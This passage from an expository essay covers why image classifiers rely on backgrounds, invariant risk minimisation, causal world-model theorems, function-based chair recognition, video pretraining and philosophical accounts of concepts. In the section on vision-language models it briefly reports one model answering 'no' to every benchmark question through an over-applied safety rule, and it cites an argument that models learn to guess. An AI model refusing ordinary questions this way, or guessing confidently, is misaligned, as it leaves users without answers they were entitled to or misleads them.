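Here Rₑ is the average loss in environment e. Minimising the sum favours accuracy, and the condition excludes features such as pasture, for which the best classifier differs between environments.

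Checking the condition exactly would require finding the best classifier in every environment for each candidate encoder. The practical version instead adds a penalty, which is positive when multiplying all the network's scores by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the loss in any environment. A classifier that uses only pasture and is trained on equal numbers of pictures from both countries would treat pasture as 5.7 to 1 evidence for a cow. That is overconfident in the first country and underconfident in the second, so rescaling the scores would reduce the loss in both, and the penalty is positive. A setting called λ determines how much weight the penalty gets relative to accuracy.

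Arjovsky and colleagues tested the method on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits coloured red or green. The network had to separate low digits from high ones. The researchers had flipped a quarter of the labels, so a network that read every digit correctly would score 75%. Colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test.

| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
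|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The method removed most of the network's reliance on colour without anyone specifying that colour was the problem. However, it needed the shortcut's strength to differ between environments. If colour had agreed with the label 80% of the time in both, the penalty would not have discouraged the network from using it. Nor would the penalty discourage a classifier from relying on an ear tag that every sheep wears in every country.

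The method also does not distinguish cause from effect. Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that, in their version of the problem, the same classifier is best whether we describe the label as causing the stable features or the stable features as causing the label. Finding stable features is therefore evidence of a causal cue only in the first sense.

### Where the method fails

Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that invariant risk minimisation needs many environments, even with unlimited pictures from each. Suppose the scenery varies in two ways, grass and fences, and a network measures each as a number that is positive on average for pictures with sheep and equally negative for the rest. In one country the averages for sheep pictures are 1 for grass and 2 for fences, and in another they are 2 and 1. Both averages change between countries, but their sum is 3 in each. If the random variation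 around the averages is also the same, one classifier based on that sum is best in both countries, so invariant risk minimisation accepts it.

Adding the sum to the animal's own features also lowers the training loss, so the method uses both rather than the animal's features alone. In a third country without the usual grass and fences, relying on the sum would cause the classifier to make errors. A training environment with averages of 2 and 2 would have exposed the problem, because no combination of grass and fences is equally informative in all three countries.

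For images that are a linear mixture of their features, the general result is that robust recognition requires more environments than there are ways the scenery can vary. Real scenery varies in a great many ways, but the 2018 camera-trap study had only ten training cameras.

The result is worse for networks that can compute anything. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a classifier that uses only the animal when the scenery resembles a training environment, and uses the scenery as well when it doesn't. This classifier incurs almost no penalty during training. In a sufficiently different environment it behaves like an ordinarily trained classifier, and its accuracy can be close to zero if the scenery's link to the label is reversed there. The proof shows that the penalty does not rule out such a classifier, but not that training tends to find it. Arjovsky and colleagues had been unable to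 prove a guarantee for this case.

Practical tests were also discouraging. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine methods, including invariant risk minimisation, Group DRO and ordinary training, by training 45,900 networks. Lopez-Paz had also co-written the 2019 paper. The seven datasets included Colored MNIST and the camera-trap images from the American Southwest, and each test used an environment left out of training. The paper concluded that careful ordinary training performed as well as the best methods available.

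On four of the datasets, ordinary training also beat the best published results, by 0.8 to 2 percentage points. That comparison is less informative, because on two of the four Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a larger network than most earlier work had. In their own tests, every method used the same network for a given dataset and had the same number of tuning attempts.

Invariant risk minimisation is particularly hard to tune because developers must choose λ without access to the test environment. On Colored MNIST, a developer who chose by accuracy on the training environments would pick ordinary training, at 87.4%, over the method that works, at 70.8%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. They also note that Colored MNIST is the only one of their seven datasets in which the environment clearly changes how images relate to labels,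 so most of their tests may not involve the kind of shortcut the method was designed to remove.

*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) suggests that penalties of this kind hurt because they raise ordinary training error, and proposes reducing the penalty only as far as possible without raising that error. Applied strictly, this would rule out the right solution on Colored MNIST, which is to ignore colour, because doing so lowers training accuracy. The proposal makes more sense when the object alone is enough to label the training pictures.

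*Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2025) extends the idea to data without labels. But the recent gains described earlier came mainly from other approaches, such as adapting CLIP to camera traps or swapping backgrounds. Swapping backgrounds doesn't require many environments because people tell the network which part of the picture is the animal.

### When robustness requires a causal model

Invariant risk minimisation assumes that stable features are enough for robust recognition. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, ask what a system must have learned if it copes with a much wider range of changes. Their theorem is about agents, which are systems that make decisions to achieve a high reward. A classifier counts as an agent because it decides on a label, and a lower loss can be treated as a higher reward. An agent's regret is the average reward it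 loses by not following the best possible rule.

The theorem is roughly that an agent with low regret under a large enough set of interventions must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. The model covers everything that influences the payoff, including what influences the information the agent receives. The model is exact when regret is zero, and its errors grow in proportion to regret when regret is small. The converse also holds, since an accurate causal model is enough to work out good decisions after any of these interventions.

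The assumptions are demanding:

- The agent's decision does not affect the things it is deciding about. This is true of a classifier, since labelling a sheep does not move it.
- No single rule is best in every version of the environment.
- The agent does well after interventions on every relevant variable, and after any random mixture of such interventions.

The theorem also excludes a negligible set of finely balanced cases, in which a variable influences the outcome without ever changing the best decision. In the main interpretation, the agent knows which intervention has taken place. Coping with unknown changes is harder, so it requires at least the same knowledge.

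The proof recovers the causal model by finding where the agent changes its answer. Suppose an agent has to say whether a sheep is on a hillside it can't see, and gets one point for a correct answer. Someone lays turf on the hillside, and we want to know p, the probability that a sheep is then there. A single answer from the agent reveals only whether p is above a half.

We can find p, the exact probability of a sheep when someone lays turf, by mixing two interventions. On a fraction q of days, someone lays the turf and leaves any sheep alone. On the other days, someone lays the turf and removes any sheep. The probability of a sheep is then q × p, and the best answer changes from "not sheep" to "sheep" when this passes 0.5. If the agent switches at q = 0.625, then p = 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8. If repeating the procedure with gravel gives a different probability, the ground influences whether sheep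 come.

An agent that knew only how often grass and sheep appear together could not do this reliably. The correlation might exist because sheep seek out grass, or because the farmer who sows the grass also brings the sheep. Laying turf would attract sheep in the first case but not the second, so the best answers differ even if the old photographs are the same. Richens and Everitt show that repeating such steps for each variable can recover the full causal model. They tested the procedure on 1,000 simulated environments with two hidden variables.

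The result limits what a system can learn from photographs and labels. Even unlimited examples from one training mix are generally not enough to determine which variable causes which. Without further assumptions or data from changed environments, no one can therefore guarantee that a system trained only on such a mix will cope with all these interventions.

### Whether the theorem covers a change of background

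A classifier that is robust only to changes of background does not meet the theorem's conditions. Suppose a sheep's outline is always visible and determines the label. Then the best rule is to answer "sheep" whenever the outline is there, whether the background is grass, sand or a kitchen. The answer never switches as the background changes, so there are no switching points from which to recover a causal model. Richens and Everitt exclude such tasks because an agent could generalise in them without learning anything about its environment.

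But when the outline is ambiguous, as with CLIP and the water snakes, the best label depends on how common each species is in the current setting, so it can change when the mix of species changes. An ordinary classifier has fixed weights, so it gives the same answer to the same picture whatever the mix. By the theorem's second assumption, no such fixed rule is best everywhere, so this classifier can't have zero regret under all the interventions.

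Richens and Everitt expect that systems robust to fewer changes will still have learned some causal knowledge, though less than a full model. A classifier that withstands changes of background might have learned little more than that moving an animal does not change its species. It might not have learned even that, since a classifier that never uses the background could behave the same way without representing this fact.

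Even a classifier that met all the conditions might not have learned that sheep graze. The theorem requires a model of the influences on the payoff and on the picture, but someone has to choose the variables. One model might include grazing as a step between being a sheep and standing on grass. Another might leave out that step and simply make grass more likely when the animal is a sheep. Both can correctly predict the effects of changing the variables they contain. The theorem would require knowledge of grazing only if the interventions included changes to it, such as feeding the flock indoors.

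The theorem does not require the classifier to have learned anything about what a sheep does after the photograph is taken, such as walking away or eating, because that affects neither the picture nor the correct label.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a later theorem about agents that can achieve long sequences of goals in an environment they observe completely. Anyone who knows such an agent's choices can recover a model of what each action is likely to do, and the model becomes more accurate as the sequences get longer. For an event with a probability of one half, an agent that always did as well as possible on sequences of 51 goals would yield an estimate within 0.1 of the true value.

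They also prove that this fails for agents concerned only with the next step. Even if such an agent always chooses best, its choices need not reveal anything useful about the probabilities. This doesn't contradict the 2024 theorem, because the agents in the later paper act in an environment whose rules stay the same. In the 2024 theorem, an agent making a single decision reveals a causal model by adapting to changes in its environment.

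A classifier does not act on its surroundings, so the later theorem does not apply to it directly. The theorem would apply more naturally to a robot sheepdog that could drive a flock through any requested series of gates. If the robot could observe everything relevant and succeeded reliably, its choices would have to contain information about how sheep move when a dog approaches. A classifier does not need that information.

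## Recognising things by function and behaviour

A classifier trained on labelled photographs never learns what sheep do, which may be one reason it relies on grass. One could claim that a system has to perceive a thing's function or behaviour at the moment it recognises the thing. A separate claim is that learning from function or behaviour, for example by training on video, makes a system better at recognising things in still images.

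People recognise a sheep in a photograph, where it doesn't walk, eat or run from anything, so it is hard to maintain that recognising an animal depends on seeing its behaviour. It is more plausible that people recognise artefacts by their function. Chairs, for example, come in so many shapes that the main thing they share may be that people can sit on them.

### Chairs as things to sit on

Stark and Bowyer (1991) built a program that recognised chairs by their function, without any stored chair shapes. Its input was a three-dimensional model of an object, given as a list of flat faces and corners. It defined a chair as an object that provides a surface to sit on, stable support and, for some types of chair, support for the back or arms. The program checked for these with geometric tests of size, angle, stability, closeness and clear space, using limits from research on ergonomic design.

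Stark and Bowyer give the example of an armchair lying in an arbitrary position. The program first lists the surfaces that are large enough for a seat but too small for a couch or table top, which are the seat, its underside and the backrest. It then turns the chair to make each surface level and measures that surface's height. It rejects the backrest because nothing would hold it at the height of a seat.

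The program then tests stability. It finds the points where the object would touch the ground and checks that the centre of mass is above the area they enclose, then repeats the check with a person's weight at various places on the seat. The underside fails at this stage, so only the real seat is left. The program then finds an upright surface close to the seat and a level surface on each side, and classifies the object as an armchair.

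The system accepted 37 of the 38 objects that their designers considered chairs, but also 17 of the 63 that they did not, including a trash can, which provides a seat when upside down. Stark and Bowyer's *Indexing Function-Based Categories for Generic Recognition* describes a later version that analysed more than 250 objects. Its classifications differed from people's mostly for objects that, like the trash can, could serve as a chair or some other known object if turned a certain way.

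Bicici and St. Amant (2003) point out that the definition of a chair as "something that you can sit on" also covers the floor, food and other people. A definition by parts, such as legs and a back, is too narrow because it leaves out overturned pails, which we might want to include. An upturned trash can is a good answer to "Where could I sit?" but a bad answer to "Which of these is a chair?", and an image classifier has to answer the second question.

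Information about how people usually use objects could narrow definitions based on function, since people can sit on most tables but tend to choose sofas. Delaitre, Sivic and colleagues (2012) trained a system to label parts of a scene using videos of people. Adding information about people's poses to the system's other features raised its score from 76 to 81 for walls and from 53 to 69 for ceilings. Because people don't physically use ceilings, some of the benefit probably came from knowing where things are in relation to people rather than what they are for.

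### Dropping a simulated body onto the object

Grabner, Gall and Van Gool's *What Makes a Chair a Chair?* (2011) describes a system that searches a three-dimensional model of a scene for places where an imagined human figure could sit. After training on a few chairs, the system also found benches and sofas.

That system fits the figure to the object by geometry alone. Wu, Misra and Chirikjian (2019), in *Is That a Chair?*, added gravity, friction and collisions. Their program works in four steps:

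1. It drops the object onto a flat floor from many starting orientations and records the positions in which it comes to rest.
2. For each resting position, it drops a jointed human figure onto the object 54 times, facing 18 directions and starting from three places.
3. It checks whether the figure has ended up sitting. The joints must be bent roughly as in a model sitting posture, the torso more or less upright and the thighs roughly level. The figure must also be at a suitable height, with both thighs and either its head or its chest touching the object.
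4. It selects the resting position with the best combination of number and height of successful sits. It calls the object a chair if there are enough of these sits or they are good enough, provided that their average quality is not too low.

Wu and colleagues set the thresholds using 20 chairs, then tested the program on 300 computer models of household objects. Of these, 98 were chairs that someone could sit on, so always answering "not a chair" would have been right 67% of the time. They compared the program with two neural networks that classify an object from pictures of several sides. The networks had trained on thousands of computer models, including hundreds of chairs.

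| Method | Objects upright | Objects turned at random |
|---|---|---|
| Network using 20 views | 99.3% | 83.0% |
| Network using 12 views | 98.7% | 86.3% |
| Simulated sitting | not reported | 97.7% |

The networks were slightly better than the program when the objects stood upright and much worse when they did not. An unusual orientation is a kind of out-of-distribution test, and the program may have passed it because its first step searches for every way the object could stand, which the networks could not do, rather than because it tests for sitting. Showing the networks each resting position from that step, or training them on randomly rotated objects, might remove much of their disadvantage.

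The program also had more help than its 20 training chairs suggest. Wu and colleagues gave it the definition of a chair, the body, the laws of physics and the criteria for sitting, whereas the networks had to learn what chairs look like from examples.

The program wrongly accepted a TV stand because the figure could lean back against its open door, and a radio because the figure could lean against the antenna. It treated every object as one rigid piece, so it could not account for a door swinging or an antenna bending.

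However, the program rejected a chair with no seat and another with only two legs, both of which the networks called chairs when they were upright. These rejections count as successes only because Wu and colleagues had decided to classify objects by whether someone could sit on them. Many people would still call a chair with no seat a chair, though a broken one.

The program also found the right way up for all 50 real chairs scanned with a depth camera. That part of the test included only chairs, so it doesn't show how often the program would accept a real TV stand as a chair.

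### Why the method suits chairs better than sheep

A chair is useful because its shape fits a human body, and a program can test that fit from the shape and some physics. No similar test would identify a sheep. Simulating a person sitting on a model of an animal will not reveal what the animal eats, and a rigid model of a sheep might pass the test for a stool. Knowing that an animal grazes would not identify it as a sheep either, since goats and cows also graze. A sheep is still a sheep when it is asleep and doing hardly any of the things that distinguish sheep from other animals.

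Even function-based chair recognisers don't require anyone to use the chair. Bowyer and Stark (1993), in *Beyond pure static shape in function-based object recognition*, observed that the few function-based recognisers then described all took a static shape as input. A later system, described in *Function from visual analysis and physical interaction* (Sutton, Stark and Bowyer, 1998), also planned physical interactions with furniture and dishes, but the others inferred an object's use from its shape. These shape-based systems show that knowledge about human bodies can help a system interpret shapes, but not that it must perceive sitting to recognise a chair.

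Shape-based inference of this kind might help with the background problem for artefacts, since a chair supports a person just as well on a beach as in a kitchen. But it first needs an accurate three-dimensional model of the chair, separate from its surroundings. Stark and Bowyer's program received such models, as did Wu and colleagues' program in its main test, so neither had to find the chair in a photograph.

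### Recognition from movement alone

People can recognise an animal without seeing it move, but movement alone can also be enough. In the 1970s, the psychologist Gunnar Johansson attached small lights to the joints of people moving in the dark. Viewers who saw only the moving dots quickly recognised a person walking, but a single still frame looked like a meaningless scatter.

Such displays contain no scenery, skin or clothing, so the viewers must have used the movement. The way the dots move together reveals which joints are connected and how long the limbs are. Viewers may therefore have worked out the shape of a body, which a clear photograph shows directly, and recognised that shape without relying on knowledge of what people do.

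The same displays would make a good test for networks trained on video. A moving-dot film of a sheep shows neither fleece nor grass, so a model that could tell it from similar films of dogs and goats would have learned something about how sheep are built or how they move. The test would need sheep walking in different directions and at different speeds, or the model might succeed by learning that sheep moved more slowly than the other animals in its training films.

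### Whether video training improves recognition of still images

Video might help a network separate an animal from its surroundings, because a walking sheep moves while the grass stays still. The newborn chicks had the same kind of clue.

Parthasarathy, Eslami and colleagues (2022), in *Self-supervised video pretraining yields human-aligned visual representations*, trained a network called VITO on pairs of frames from short video clips. The training made the representations of two frames similar if they came from the same clip and different if they came from different videos. The network also learned which parts of each frame to weight more heavily when comparing frames.

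After this training, the researchers tested the network on still images. One test, ImageNet-A, consists of natural photographs that ImageNet classifiers tend to get wrong. Another used drawings, blurred or noisy pictures, and pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. For this second test they measured error consistency, which is how much a model and people tend to get the same images right and wrong, beyond what chance would produce given their accuracies.

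| Training | Accuracy on ImageNet-A | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled photographs | 2.2% | 0.329 |
| Unlabelled photographs (MoCLR) | 3.7% | 0.335 |
| Photographs altered to mislead the network (L2-Robust) | 2.1% | 0.389 |
| Video, VITO | 5.4% | 0.422 |
| Video, R3M | not reported | 0.054 |

VITO's errors were closest to people's, but R3M, another network trained on video, made errors that hardly resembled people's. R3M was trained on first-person video and scored only 13% on ordinary ImageNet photographs, so Parthasarathy and colleagues think its training videos did not prepare it for ImageNet's objects. Two other video-trained networks scored 0.4% and 0.5% on ImageNet-A, below the network trained on labelled photographs. Training on video therefore does not by itself make a network better at recognising still images or more like people.

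VITO's result on ImageNet-A is also less impressive than it looks in the table, because DINO, which trains on unlabelled photographs, scored 5.0%, almost the same as VITO. On a test made from video frames, VITO had a clearer advantage over the network trained on labelled photographs. It was about 3 points more accurate on the clearest frame of each clip (70.6% against 67.7%) and about 5 points more accurate when the test also covered frames up to ten steps away.

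The choice of videos makes it hard to credit these gains to movement. Parthasarathy and colleagues searched for clips whose titles named one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. They then ran an ImageNet classifier on the first 100 frames of each clip and kept the clip if the classifier gave the right label at least once. This left 1.18 million of 5 million clips. The selection therefore reflected some of what the classifier had learned from labels, and it may have removed many clips of animals in unusual places, since such classifiers tend to miss them.

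The training method also does little to stop the network from relying on grass. The two frames come from a 2.56-second clip, and a grazing sheep will usually still be in the same field at the end. The network can therefore match the frames by the sheep, the grass or both. Clips of a sheep walking from a field into a barn would be more useful, because only the sheep would stay the same.

Some evidence suggests that VITO did give more weight to objects. Parthasarathy and colleagues compared the image regions that VITO weighted most with those that people found important for recognising the object. VITO's agreement score was 47.7, compared with 41.8 for a version of CLIP and 34.4 for the network trained on labelled photographs. But they read VITO's and CLIP's regions directly from the networks' own weighting of the image, and calculated the third network's regions by measuring how its output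 responded to small changes in the pixels. The comparison with CLIP is therefore fairer, and it shows a smaller difference.

V-JEPA 2, a much larger and more recent model, learned from video by predicting the representation of hidden parts of a clip from the visible parts. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) tested the trained network by fitting probes to it for six tasks. The network beat the best existing models on the three tasks that required recognising movement across several frames, such as identifying gestures and types of dive. On the three that a model could mostly solve from a single frame, which included labelling ImageNet photographs, the paper describes it only as "competitive".

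A version trained further on recordings of a robot arm learned to predict how a scene would change when the arm moved. Given pictures of the goal, it chose movements whose predicted results matched them. In two laboratories absent from the training recordings, it picked up and placed a cup in 80% of trials and a box in 65%. When it only had to grasp the object, it succeeded in 65% of trials with the cup and 25% with the box. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

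Predicting what will happen to a cup when the gripper closes on it is closer to knowing what things do than labelling the cup is. But it doesn't show that the model recognises cups as a kind, because the model compared predicted scenes with pictures of the goal and never had to classify an unfamiliar object as a cup or something else.

In *The JEPA Predictor*, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) directly compare image and video training, but for only one component. They took the component that fills in hidden regions from V-JEPA 2, which was trained on video, and from I-JEPA, a similar model trained on still images. They attached each component to four other networks, including CLIP, hid the middle of each test picture and trained a probe to name the object. The component trained on images helped more with all four networks. On dog breeds, with 77% of the picture hidden, it raised one network's accuracy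 by 9.6 points, compared with 4.3 for the component trained on video.

Nguyen and Nguyen suggest that the image-trained component did better because the tests also used still images. Their result does not show that V-JEPA 2's main network learned less about objects. The tests also hid objects rather than showing them in unusual settings, and the two may call for opposite abilities. With 77% of the picture hidden, only a narrow border was left, which would mostly show scenery and any parts of the object that reached the edge. CLIP with the image-trained component still classified about 97% of the ImageNet-9 pictures correctly. If it did so partly by inferring the object from its surroundings, the same ability could mislead it about a sheep in a kitchen.

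These studies don't show whether video training makes recognition less dependent on the background. To find out, researchers could train one network on video frames in their original order and another on the same frames as separate pictures, then test both on the same objects against different backgrounds. Because both networks would see the same frames, a better choice of videos could not explain any advantage for the first.

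### Knowing facts about sheep and recognising them

Vision-language models have learned about behaviour from text. They can usually say that sheep eat grass, live in flocks and run from dogs. The ORIC results showed that these models still often misjudge objects in odd settings, so such knowledge is not enough for reliable recognition. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, GPT-5 correctly reported a computer mouse in an office picture but missed a prominent train. In a picture of a baseball field, it correctly said that there was no car but reported a ball that wasn't there.

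Bad labels explain few of the errors on the benchmark. When Li and colleagues checked 300 questions by hand, they found problems with only 2% of them.

GPT-5's knowledge of where things belong may have contributed to its mistakes. It missed more than a quarter of the objects it had judged out of place when given only their names. Li and colleagues suggest that the scene determines the answer when the object is unclear, as in the calculation for the sheep. They also cite an argument that models learn to guess because training scores answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know".

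On this account, it matters which facts a model has learned and how it applies them. The fact that sheep eat grass is a reason to expect them in fields rather than kitchens. But a sheep carried indoors is still a sheep, which is a reason to give the kitchen less weight once the animal's shape is clear. A model could state both facts when prompted and still weigh the evidence in a picture as if it had learned only the first.

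Factors unrelated to what a model knows about sheep or trains can also determine its answers. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision answered "no" to every question in the benchmark and scored 33.3. Li and colleagues attribute this to a safety rule about identifying people that the model had learned to apply too widely.

Two programs that only detect named objects scored 72.5 and 72.0, below GPT-5's 78.6 but above many of the vision-language models, most of which scored between 60 and 77. A model with extensive verbal knowledge of objects therefore does not necessarily recognise them better than a program that cannot describe them. The comparison does not isolate the effect of verbal knowledge, because the programs also differ in their design and training images.

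These results show that a model can store knowledge about a kind of object without relying on it for recognition, but they don't show why. As with the classifiers, a model may not have encoded enough detail about the object, or it may have given that detail too little weight. Models did better when Yang and colleagues told them to look for misleading features, which suggests that poor weighting causes at least some of the errors.

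A more direct test would measure the same model's verbal knowledge and visual recognition of the same animals. Researchers could ask it whether a sheep in a kitchen is still a sheep, what a shorn sheep looks like and how a sheep differs from a goat, and then show it matched photographs of sheep and goats in fields and kitchens. If its accuracy in kitchens was no better for animals it described well than for those it described badly, its verbal knowledge would probably play little part in recognition. If its accuracy rose only after it had listed the differences between the animals, it would have the relevant knowledge but not use it unprompted.

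## What it takes to have the concept of a sheep

A vision-language model may be able to explain how a sheep differs from a goat and still fail to recognise a sheep in a kitchen. Whether it has the concept of a sheep depends on what having a concept requires, and philosophers disagree about that. Two imaginary classifiers that do nothing but label photographs help show where their views differ. The grass-bound classifier answers "sheep" if and only if a photograph contains grass. The flawless classifier labels every photograph correctly.

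### Telling sheep from everything else

On the simplest view, anyone or anything that can reliably tell sheep from other things has the concept of a sheep. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, uses a similar account, which ties concepts to abilities and doesn't require consciousness. He distinguishes a concept's extension, the things it applies to, from its meaning, which includes links to other concepts, such as the fact that a cat is an animal and usually has fur. A network has learned the extension if its activity separates those things from everything else. Räz thinks networks can learn some of the meaning too, because a network that classifies cats and dogs apparently learns features, such as fur and paws, that it uses for both.

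Whether the grass-bound classifier counts as having the concept of a sheep depends on the photographs used to test it. It would be right 87.5% of the time on the training mix from the earlier calculation, but would do no better than guessing on a collection where grass is equally common with and without sheep. If the training mix were the only test, almost any successful shortcut would count as a concept.

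Requiring someone to tell sheep from other animals in every case would be too strict a test of whether they have the concept. Few people would pass, because some breeds of sheep have hair instead of wool and look much like goats. Lovering and Pavlick point out in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022) that someone who mistakes a cat for a skunk may still have the concept of a cat. They asked 150 people to sort abstract patterns into 18 kinds, and the majority answer was right only 63% of the time, partly because people found it hard to see whether an edge was clean or fuzzy, even though they surely knew what "fuzzy" means.

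Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, treats learning a concept as a matter of degree. For example, a child may have learned to add positive numbers but not negative ones. A reasonable standard for having the concept of a sheep would be recognising sheep in clear cases, such as a large, well-lit animal in any setting. The flawless classifier meets that standard, but the one that recognises sheep only on grass doesn't.

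Two systems can sort the same photographs by different concepts. Räz discusses network dissection, which compares the image regions that most strongly activate a unit in a network with regions labelled, for example, "airplane". In a network trained to recognise scenes such as hangars and airfields, some units matched "airplane". Räz objects that the network may be detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars where we see a plane.

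Researchers can test for this by showing the network shiny tubes that aren't planes, and Räz recommends combining several methods and using artificial images. Each such test rules out some of the other concepts the network might have learned, but never all of them. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that the same is true of people, since pointing at rabbits can never establish whether a foreign word means "rabbit" or "connected parts of a rabbit". This kind of doubt is therefore no special reason to deny that networks have concepts. A more serious possibility is that the flawless classifier has learned "thing that looks like a sheep" instead of "sheep", since ordinary photographs of sheep fit both concepts.

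### Why the answer means "sheep" and not "sheep or grassy hill"

When a classifier labels an image of an empty pasture "sheep", we call it a mistake. This assumes that the internal state behind the label is about sheep, which is hard to justify. Some philosophers hold that a mental state gets its content, or what it is about, from its causes. In the crudest version of this theory, a state means whatever causes it. If both sheep and grassy hills cause the state, it means "sheep or grassy hill", and the label is correct for the empty pasture. This version makes mistakes impossible, because anything that causes the state becomes part of what it means. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, after the "or" in the state's meaning.

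The grass-bound classifier is an extreme case because the animal makes no difference to its answer. "Grass" would therefore describe what its state means better than "sheep or grassy hill". The longer description is a better fit for Azure's image service, which seemed to respond to fur and green hills together.

One proposed solution is to count only causes that operate in normal conditions as part of a mental state's meaning. Someone might mistake a fox for a dog in fog but not in good light at close range, so foxes would not be part of what their "dog" state means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* adds that if someone confuses the two even in good conditions, perhaps their state means only "member of the dog family". This solution doesn't help with a classifier that reports sheep on clearly visible, empty hills, because the viewing conditions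 are already good. The only reason to call empty hills abnormal would be that we had already decided the classifier's state should mean "sheep". The entry identifies this kind of circularity as a recurring problem for causal theories and says that no solution is generally accepted.

Fred Dretske's solution relies on function. A stuck fuel gauge is wrong about the tank because its function is to indicate how much fuel there is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, Dretske holds that one state of affairs indicates another if, given certain background conditions, the second is certain whenever the first occurs. An internal state represents what it has the function of indicating. It can get that function from a process, such as learning, that recruited it because it indicated that thing. Once the state has the function, it can fail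 to perform it, and that failure is a mistake.

This strict definition is hard to apply to a classifier. In the training mix above, only 83% of the photographs with grass contain a sheep. The grass-bound classifier's state therefore never indicated sheep in Dretske's sense, so training can't have recruited it for doing so. If grass and sheep had always appeared together in training, the state would have indicated both with certainty.

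Dretske saw a similar difficulty in some ocean bacteria. They contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north and so down to the oxygen-free sediment where they thrive. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. The bacteria have made a mistake if the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the magnetic field, and the magnets' history is consistent with both functions.

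Dretske proposed that a creature can represent sheep only if it can learn new ways of detecting them. If it can always add another cue, such as bleating, its internal state can't be about a fixed list of cues instead of sheep. Barry Loewer objected that the list does become fixed when the creature dies and stops learning. A classifier's list becomes fixed much sooner, because developers normally stop changing its weights before they put it to use. Dretske later stopped treating this ability to learn as necessary for having representational content at all.

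Ruth Millikan looks instead at whoever or whatever uses the representation, which she calls its consumer. In an example from *Teleosemantics* (2016), one monkey gives an alarm call and others respond. The call's meaning depends on when the response would help the monkeys survive. A call that sends them up a tree could therefore mean that a leopard is near, even if the caller often mistakes shadows for leopards.

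Millikan's theory gives a clear answer for classifiers in use. If a farmer sends a dog to the hill whenever the classifier reports sheep, the trip is worthwhile only if there are sheep there. The report therefore means "sheep", and the classifier is wrong when it reports sheep in an empty pasture. The theory allows the producer and consumer of a signal to be different creatures, as they are with the monkeys, so the report can have this meaning for the classifier even though the farmer is the one who acts on it. A bigger worry is that the theory also requires consumers to have used the signal successfully in the past, and requires this use to help explain why the signal exists. A classifier that nobody has used outside a benchmark has no such history.

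Training on labels might give a classifier's "sheep" score a function. It keeps the weights that make scores match labels, so the score's most plausible function is to be high when an annotator would write "sheep". That amounts to detecting sheep if annotators are always right, but not if they consistently call hair sheep "goats". In either case, the labels determine which answers are wrong, but not what the network's internal states represent. Training may have kept one of those states because it detects grass, which helped the scores match the labels. That state's function would then be to detect grass, even though the final answer is labelled "sheep".

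The annotators could label photographs "sheep" only because they already had the concept. If the classifier's function comes from them, its answers may have meaning only because people assigned it, just as people made a red octagon mean "stop". But children also learn words from adults who correct them, and we still consider a child's thoughts about sheep her own. The more important difference may be that the child uses her recognition of a sheep to decide what to do, such as whether to offer it hay, while the classifier does nothing with its answer.

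### The parrot that says "red"

A thermostat's function is to indicate temperature, but few people would say it has the concept of temperature. Robert Brandom, who builds on the work of Wilfrid Sellars, thinks it lacks a further ability. Wanderer notes in *Parrots* that Brandom often introduces his view by asking how a parrot trained to say "that's red" whenever it sees something red differs from a person who says the same thing in the same situations.

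A parrot can sort red things from others as well as a person can. Brandom argues that the parrot doesn't understand its response, because understanding a concept means knowing in practice how to make inferences with it. The person knows that a red thing is coloured and isn't green, and can give a reason for thinking that something is red. For Brandom (2018), a sentence has meaning because of its role in reasoning, as a premise or a conclusion. Someone who understands "that's a sheep" can conclude that the animal had a mother, and would withdraw the statement on discovering that it was a stuffed toy.

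On this view, the flawless classifier lacks the concept of a sheep, much as a parrot trained to say the word would, because it can't infer anything from "sheep" or withdraw the answer in light of a fact that isn't in the photograph. The classifier that relies on grass lacks the concept for the same reason, so correcting that reliance would bring it no closer to having the concept. Räz's finding that networks learn shared features such as fur doesn't change this much, because although a network may treat fur as evidence for "dog", it doesn't then use "dog" as a premise.

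The main problem with Brandom's view is that it seems to deny concepts to babies and most animals. Brandom accepts a sharp division between sentience, which many animals have, and sapience, which requires reasoning with claims. Other philosophers require less for having a concept, and one of their examples is a parrot named Alex. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, describes Irene Pepperberg's work with Alex, who answered questions about whether two objects were the same or different and in which respect, such as colour or shape, even when he had never seen the objects before.

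Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels concluded from such results that an animal can have one concept only if it has a small network of concepts. To have the concept of red, it also needs concepts of a contrasting colour and of at least two properties of another kind, such as two shapes, that it can combine with the colours. Elisabeth Camp also requires that an animal be able to recombine its representations. A dog might do this if it could treat the same neighbour as a threat on one day and a hunting partner on another. She adds that the animal must be able to use a representation when the thing it represents is absent.

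Lovering and Pavlick tested networks for recombination, using criteria adapted from Fodor's theory of concepts. Their 18 kinds of pattern combined three layouts, three shapes and two types of edge. They checked whether a network:

- changed its answer when the relevant property changed,
- encoded a property such as "horizontal" in the same way in different combinations,
- kept the other properties intact when the researchers removed one from its representation,
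- lost the ability to give answers that depended on the removed property.

The five networks did well on the first three tests, although all of them did worse on the first when the patterns included colour as a shortcut. They failed the fourth. Lovering and Pavlick think their method may partly explain this failure, since it removed only one direction of the information about each property. So networks can have some of the structure that concepts need, at least for simple patterns.

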